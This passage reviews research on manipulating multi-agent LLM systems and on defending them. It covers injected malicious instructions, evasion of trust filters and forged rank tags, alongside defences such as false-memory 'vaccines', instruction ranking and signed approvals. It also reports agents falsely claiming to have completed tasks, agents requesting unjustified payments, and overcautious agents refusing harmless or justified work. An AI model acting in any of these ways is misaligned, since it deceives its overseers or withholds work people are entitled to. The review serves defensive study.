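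When four kinds of problem were present, including conflicting requests and failed operations, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5 to 31.3 per cent. The share of runs in which an agent claimed to have completed an unfinished task or taken an action it had not rose from 27.4 to 61.4 per cent, so an experimenter who relied on the agents' reports would have missed much of the decline in success.

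Lia and Dipta also recorded whether the added text reached the agent. Without this check, a low attack success rate could mean either that the agent resisted the message or that the agent never opened it.

An agent's action doesn't show whether it merely complied or changed its belief, and its messages may not show this either. In the repeated sessions of *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, summaries of the agent's reasoning mentioned which model an agent ran on in 21 of 40 cases, but the visible text did so in only one case. An experimenter who asks the agent about its belief or preference should do so after it acts, in a copy of the conversation, so that the question can't affect what the agent does.

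### Where the baseline lies

The same message can have a large or small effect depending on how likely the agent was to act without it. Suppose a message triples the odds that an agent will break a rule. If the agent breaks the rule half the time without the message, the odds go from 1 to 3 and the rate rises to 75 per cent, an effect of 25 percentage points. If it breaks the rule 1 per cent of the time without the message, the rate rises to only 2.9 per cent, an effect of about 2 points.

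Huang and Zhang observed such a difference. They asked each model about each moral case 21 times without pressure to estimate how undecided it was. A user's contrary opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on cases where the model's verdicts varied than on cases where it always gave the same verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 25.5 points on average, but by 91.7 points on the ten cases where its verdicts were most divided.

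A baseline rate of rule-breaking near 50 per cent, like the one Check Point aimed for, is therefore useful for finding which messages have any effect, but the size of the effect won't carry over to an agent that almost never breaks the rule. When the baseline is near 100 per cent, a message can hardly raise the rate, because the agent already breaks the rule almost every time.

Dangerous requests usually have baselines near zero, so an experiment may find no failures even when the true rate is high enough to matter. Bose observed no conformity in 120 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.1 per cent. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 messages a day would fail about 300 times daily. Detecting the rise from 1 to 2.9 per cent takes about 800 runs per condition, compared with fewer than 60 for the rise from 50 to 75 per cent.

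## What makes agents harder to manipulate, and what does it cost?

An agent that ignored its peers would be safe from most hostile messages, but it would also miss useful corrections from those peers and be little use in a team. Evaluating a defence therefore means measuring both the attacks it stops and the help it blocks. Some defences make an agent more suspicious or more stubborn. Others give it more information about who is speaking and what really happened, or limit what it can do once an attacker has deceived it.

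### Warnings and false memories

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents began a normal research task, the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction to carry out a reaction that would destroy the laboratory. They never sent it to the agent in charge of the laboratory's robot, because they wanted to see whether the instruction would spread. The attack succeeded if any agent told the robot to start the reaction.

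The researchers compared two defences. One was a safety instruction in every agent's system prompt. The other, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory of safely handling a different malicious request, such as an order to send the laboratory's microscope to some address. In the passive versions, agents only refused the malicious instruction, while in the active versions they also tried to stop it from spreading. To test whether the defences made agents less cooperative, the researchers gave them harmless but unusual instructions and counted how often they followed them. The table shows averages for five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

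| Defence | Attack failed (%) | Harmless instruction followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Passive instruction | 87.2 | 52.3 |
| Active instruction | 87.8 | 60.7 |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Active vaccine | 90.0 | 87.6 |

The safety instructions prevented almost half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but they also made agents refuse many harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o resisted every attack with either instruction, but the share of harmless requests it followed fell from 91.7 per cent to 26.1 per cent with the passive instruction and 16.7 per cent with the active one. The active vaccine protected agents at least as well without measurably reducing the share of harmless requests they followed. This may be because the vaccine gives agents an example of what to refuse, whereas a general warning makes them wary of anything odd.

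Some failures don't show in the averages. The passive vaccine did nothing for GPT-4o mini, which resisted only half of the attacks with or without it, and both safety instructions made GPT-3.5 more vulnerable. Each model faced only 36 attacks per defence, so the small differences between the best defences could be due to chance. A run in which the agents stopped talking also counted as a failed attack.

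All the attacks came from 12 fixed prompts, none written to get round a defence. An attacker who knew about the vaccine could avoid anything that resembled the remembered request. Neither defence is likely to help against a plausible false report, such as the altered list of unused folders.

### Resisting wrong peers and learning from right ones

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured the same kind of drawback in 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone and then again after reading scripted answers from its peers. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, one wrong peer reversed 11.2 per cent of the models' correct answers, and four peers giving the same wrong answer reversed 22.8 per cent. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, the figures were 42.5 and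 71.0 per cent.

Hussain and Nielbo then scored each defence on resistance and receptivity. Resistance is the share of correct answers that a model keeps when its peers all give the same wrong answer. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects when its peers all give the right answer. Without any defence, the models scored 74.9 per cent for resistance and 59.6 per cent for receptivity on MMLU.

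Five of the defences were prompts that asked for an immediate answer. Whenever one of them clearly raised resistance, it also lowered receptivity. The strongest, called Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 points on MMLU and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo wrote another prompt to avoid this loss of receptivity, which instructed the model to judge the answers on their merits and change its own only for a reason it could name. It raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. They attribute this to the model having only its own answer and its peers' answer to use as evidence. A prompt can make the model favour one or the other, but can't give it a way to know when the peers are right.

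Whether such a prompt is worth using depends on how often peers are wrong. Suppose they contradict a correct agent *a* times and correct a mistaken one *b* times. At the MMLU rates, Reflection changes the number of right answers by

0.079*a* − 0.153*b*

If *a* and *b* are both 100, Reflection saves about 8 correct answers and loses about 15 corrections. It breaks even when wrong contradictions are 1.9 times as common as useful corrections. A team that rarely meets an attacker would probably do worse with it, unless accepting a peer's wrong answer does much more damage than missing a correction.

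Appointing a contrarian doesn't reliably stop agents from giving in to a wrong group. One correct peer in an otherwise wrong group lowered the share of reversed answers on MMLU from 22.8 to 15.3 per cent, although Soffer and colleagues had found no such benefit on average. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer didn't clearly help agents resist.

The sixth defence asked the models to reason step by step before answering, which had also reduced conformity in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. In 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, mostly mathematics and physical science, this reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the other 37, which depend on recall, it had no clear effect on either. A correct calculation gives a model evidence independent of its peers, which can help it reject their wrong answers and accept their right ones. The gain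 in receptivity is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points. Hussain and Nielbo also divided the subjects after seeing some of the results, although a rater who knew nothing of the study classified 56 of the 57 the same way they did.

They expect that looking up a fact or running a program would help more than reasoning, but they haven't tested this. Their scripted peers also couldn't respond to the defences. An attacker who could respond might support the wrong answer with a convincing but faulty calculation.

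### Ranking every instruction

Unlike any of these prompts, the ranks that Zhang and colleagues propose specify whose instructions an agent should follow. Software wraps each instruction in a numbered tag, and the prompt begins with a rule that the lower number takes priority in a conflict. A developer could give the user rank 1, the lead agent rank 2 and the research agent rank 5.

The team tested 13 models on 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. In the programming tasks, for example, a model had to write working code while obeying the highest-ranked of several conflicting style rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 per cent, although OpenAI had reported more than 99 per cent for GPT-5 in tests with only two ranks.

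These scores understate how well the models rank instructions, because a model passed a task only if it obeyed every winning instruction. The programming tasks had six winning style rules on average. A model that followed each rule 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 53 per cent of tasks with six rules (0.9⁶), even if its code always worked.

Increasing the number of ranks from 6 to 12 lowered accuracy on the programming tasks by 6.8 to 24.1 points, depending on the model. The number of winning rules stayed the same, but the number of conflicts rose from none to as many as 11, so the conflicts may matter more than the ranks. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 15.5 per cent without reasoning to 60.9 per cent at the highest setting, but made its answers slower and more expensive. In a version where higher numbers won, small changes to the numbers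 changed the outcome of 8 to 17 per cent of tasks for five of six models, even though the numbers stayed in the same order and the changes should have made no difference.

A reliable ranking would protect an agent from a low-ranked peer that openly told it to break the user's rules, but it wouldn't help the agent detect a false report. Relayed instructions would also remain a danger if the software ranked messages by sender, because a command that the research agent copied from a web page would carry that agent's rank. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left attacks out of their tests. They warn that an attacker could put a high-ranking tag on a malicious instruction, but they didn't measure how often models would obey it.

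### Trust scores from a model's attention

A filter can remove a suspicious message before it reaches an agent. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, built one that measures a model's attention to each message. Their filter runs on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads in each. Every head gives each earlier token (a word or part of a word) a weight. For a message of *n* tokens, the filter takes the weights α₁ to αₙ that a head assigns from the last token of the input and calculates their geometric mean:

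(α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/*n*)

It then averages the results across the layers, which leaves 32 numbers per message. Six small statistical models, trained on labelled examples, use these numbers to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The filter blocks a message that exceeds the threshold for any of these faults. Attention predicted factual truth poorly, and a single threshold would have flagged a third of the messages that had no factual error. The researchers therefore had another model check doubtful claims with Google Search.

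In the main tests, the filter caught 77 to 90 per cent of malicious messages from four published attacks. It also flagged 7 to 10 per cent of messages when there was no attack and the system solved its task. One of the four was the interception attack by He, Lin and colleagues, in the version that makes a system refuse to work. The filter reduced that attack's success rate from 94.6 to 23.5 per cent on physics questions, in a system of four agents that could all talk to one another.

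For the other three attacks, He, Dai and colleagues report the share of wrong answers, which includes ordinary mistakes. In the same arrangement, the filter reduced wrong answers under one attack from 74.5 to 49.1 per cent. The filtered system gave 42.6 per cent wrong answers with no attack, so with the filter in place the attack added only 6.5 points.

The filter took 0.41 seconds per message on average. The paper states that it lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than two points, but the results show larger losses, up to 4.1 points, in six of 12 combinations of task and arrangement.

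The system also removes any agent with a violation rate above 80 per cent over its last 20 queries. In the tests, this removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. But an attacker that sent a harmful message only half the time would probably stay below the threshold. The researchers conclude that the system is robust to attackers who behave well at first or who tune their messages to get past the filter, but they tested neither. They consider tuning unrealistic because an outsider can't see the trust scores. However, the filter uses a model that anyone can download, and Ju and colleagues' insider succeeded by testing messages on an imitation of its targets. Even without tuning, the false list of unused folders would probably get through, since a web search can't check it.

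### A signed message can still be false

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 on an order and says that a person called Alice has approved it. A signature on the message proves who sent it and stops an interceptor from changing the amount. But the claim about Alice may be false, because a malicious web page misled the first agent or the agent made a mistake, and the signature will still be valid.

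Signed proof of authority can make a false claim more dangerous. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models true and false claims that looked alike. When they added authenticated proof that the sender had delegated authority, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim was false, and the increase was about as large when it was true. In a separate test, proof of identity alone didn't have this effect.

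Ghosh proposes attaching evidence to an agent's claims. Each of the agent's tool calls goes through a separate service, the signer, which keeps a log that the agent can't write to. A claim counts as proven only if the log contains a record of the event from someone other than the agent, such as the program that ran the tests or the person who gave the approval. If the agent merely reports that the tests passed, the claim is "unproven". When agents pass on an approval, such as Alice's permission to refund up to $200 on one order, they can narrow it but can't widen it.

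The receiver can check a record without the whole log. The signer computes a short digital fingerprint of every record, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left, which it signs. The sender supplies the record and the few fingerprints needed to recompute the signed one. A log of *n* records requires at most about log₂ *n* fingerprints, or 20 for a million records.

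Ghosh tested the system on 926 messages, including 712 lies. A receiver that checked only the signature accepted 643 of the lies, while one that checked the evidence accepted 10. In all 10 cases, the evidence was real but out of date. For example, a set of tests had passed, but the code had since changed and the tests now failed. The system missed two of the four targets Ghosh had set in advance. It was supposed to accept no lies and to prove at least 99 per cent of honest claims with independent evidence, but it accepted 10 lies and proved 97.4 per cent of honest claims.

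Checking a message takes about a millisecond. Running the signer and sending important tool calls through programs the agent doesn't control is a greater burden. The system covers only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that an agent reached a certain internet host, and that it wrote a file. It can't prove that a folder is unused or that one library is better than another. A deceived agent can still request anything its permissions allow, and whoever controls the signer can make a false claim look proven.

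The low error rate probably overstates the system's reliability, because Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test and fixed several flaws that earlier rounds of testing had exposed. An adversarial review also helped to find weaknesses, but the final figures come from a fixed set of lies. An attacker who studied the finished protocol might find other weaknesses.

### Separating messages, approval and action

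An agent that believes a false claim does no harm if it can't act on the claim. Zhu and colleagues separate the right to send a message, the right to approve an action and the ability to carry it out. In their example, one agent passes on a claim that someone has approved a $100 expense, and another asks the payment tool to reimburse it. Neither needs the right to approve the payment. The tool checks that the required people or services have signed an approval for this particular action and that the approval is still current.

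For an action *x*, let 𝒬ₓ be the collection of groups whose joint approval is enough. The smallest number of signers an attacker must control to get a false claim approved is

κ(*x*) = min |*Q*|, for *Q* in 𝒬ₓ

where |*Q*| is the number of signers in a group. This is 1 if a single manager can approve the payment, and 2 if any two of three managers must sign.

Four models received invalid approvals in 48 tasks where the action wasn't justified. The table shows how often each model requested the action and how often the tool carried it out.

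| Model | Requested (%) | Carried out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column occur because the tool is designed to reject every invalid approval. The experiment had no adaptive attacker, but better-worded messages could only make the agent request more payments, which the tool would still reject. This protection works only if the check covers every route to the action. An agent with general access to the computer might be able to make the payment without going through the tool.

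The check also doesn't detect false claims that have been properly approved. In a test with Llama 4 Maverick, false claims never led to an action when the attacker controlled too few signers, but always did when the attacker controlled enough. The researchers had excluded other models partly because of how those models behaved in a pilot, so this result is weak evidence about models in general.

Requiring several signatures helps only if the signers don't all make the same mistake. Suppose a message fools each of three signers 10 per cent of the time, and any two can approve a payment. If their mistakes are independent, a false claim gets through in

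3(0.1)²(0.9) + (0.1)³ = 2.8 per cent

of cases. If the message always fools all three or none, the figure is 10 per cent, the same as with one signer. Hu and Qu's safety panel failed in a similar way. Three agents that run on the same model and read the same message are therefore poor signers. A person and a program that looks up the original record would be a better pair.

Extra signatures may also stop legitimate work. In one experiment, Claude took only 0.8 per cent of justified actions under the two-of-three rule. The researchers call this a possible drawback, and it may be specific to that model and set-up. However, a rejection doesn't have to end the task. The researchers showed the models the true state of affairs after each of 257 rejected requests, and the models chose a safe next step every time, such as asking for confirmation. An agent in ordinary use would need a way to find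 this information for itself.

The terminal agent that is about to delete the family photographs can check the research agent's claim by opening the folder. If the deletion tool also required the user's approval, the terminal agent couldn't delete anything on the research agent's word alone. The user would still have to notice the photographs in the list of files to be deleted, which becomes less likely the more approval requests the user gets.
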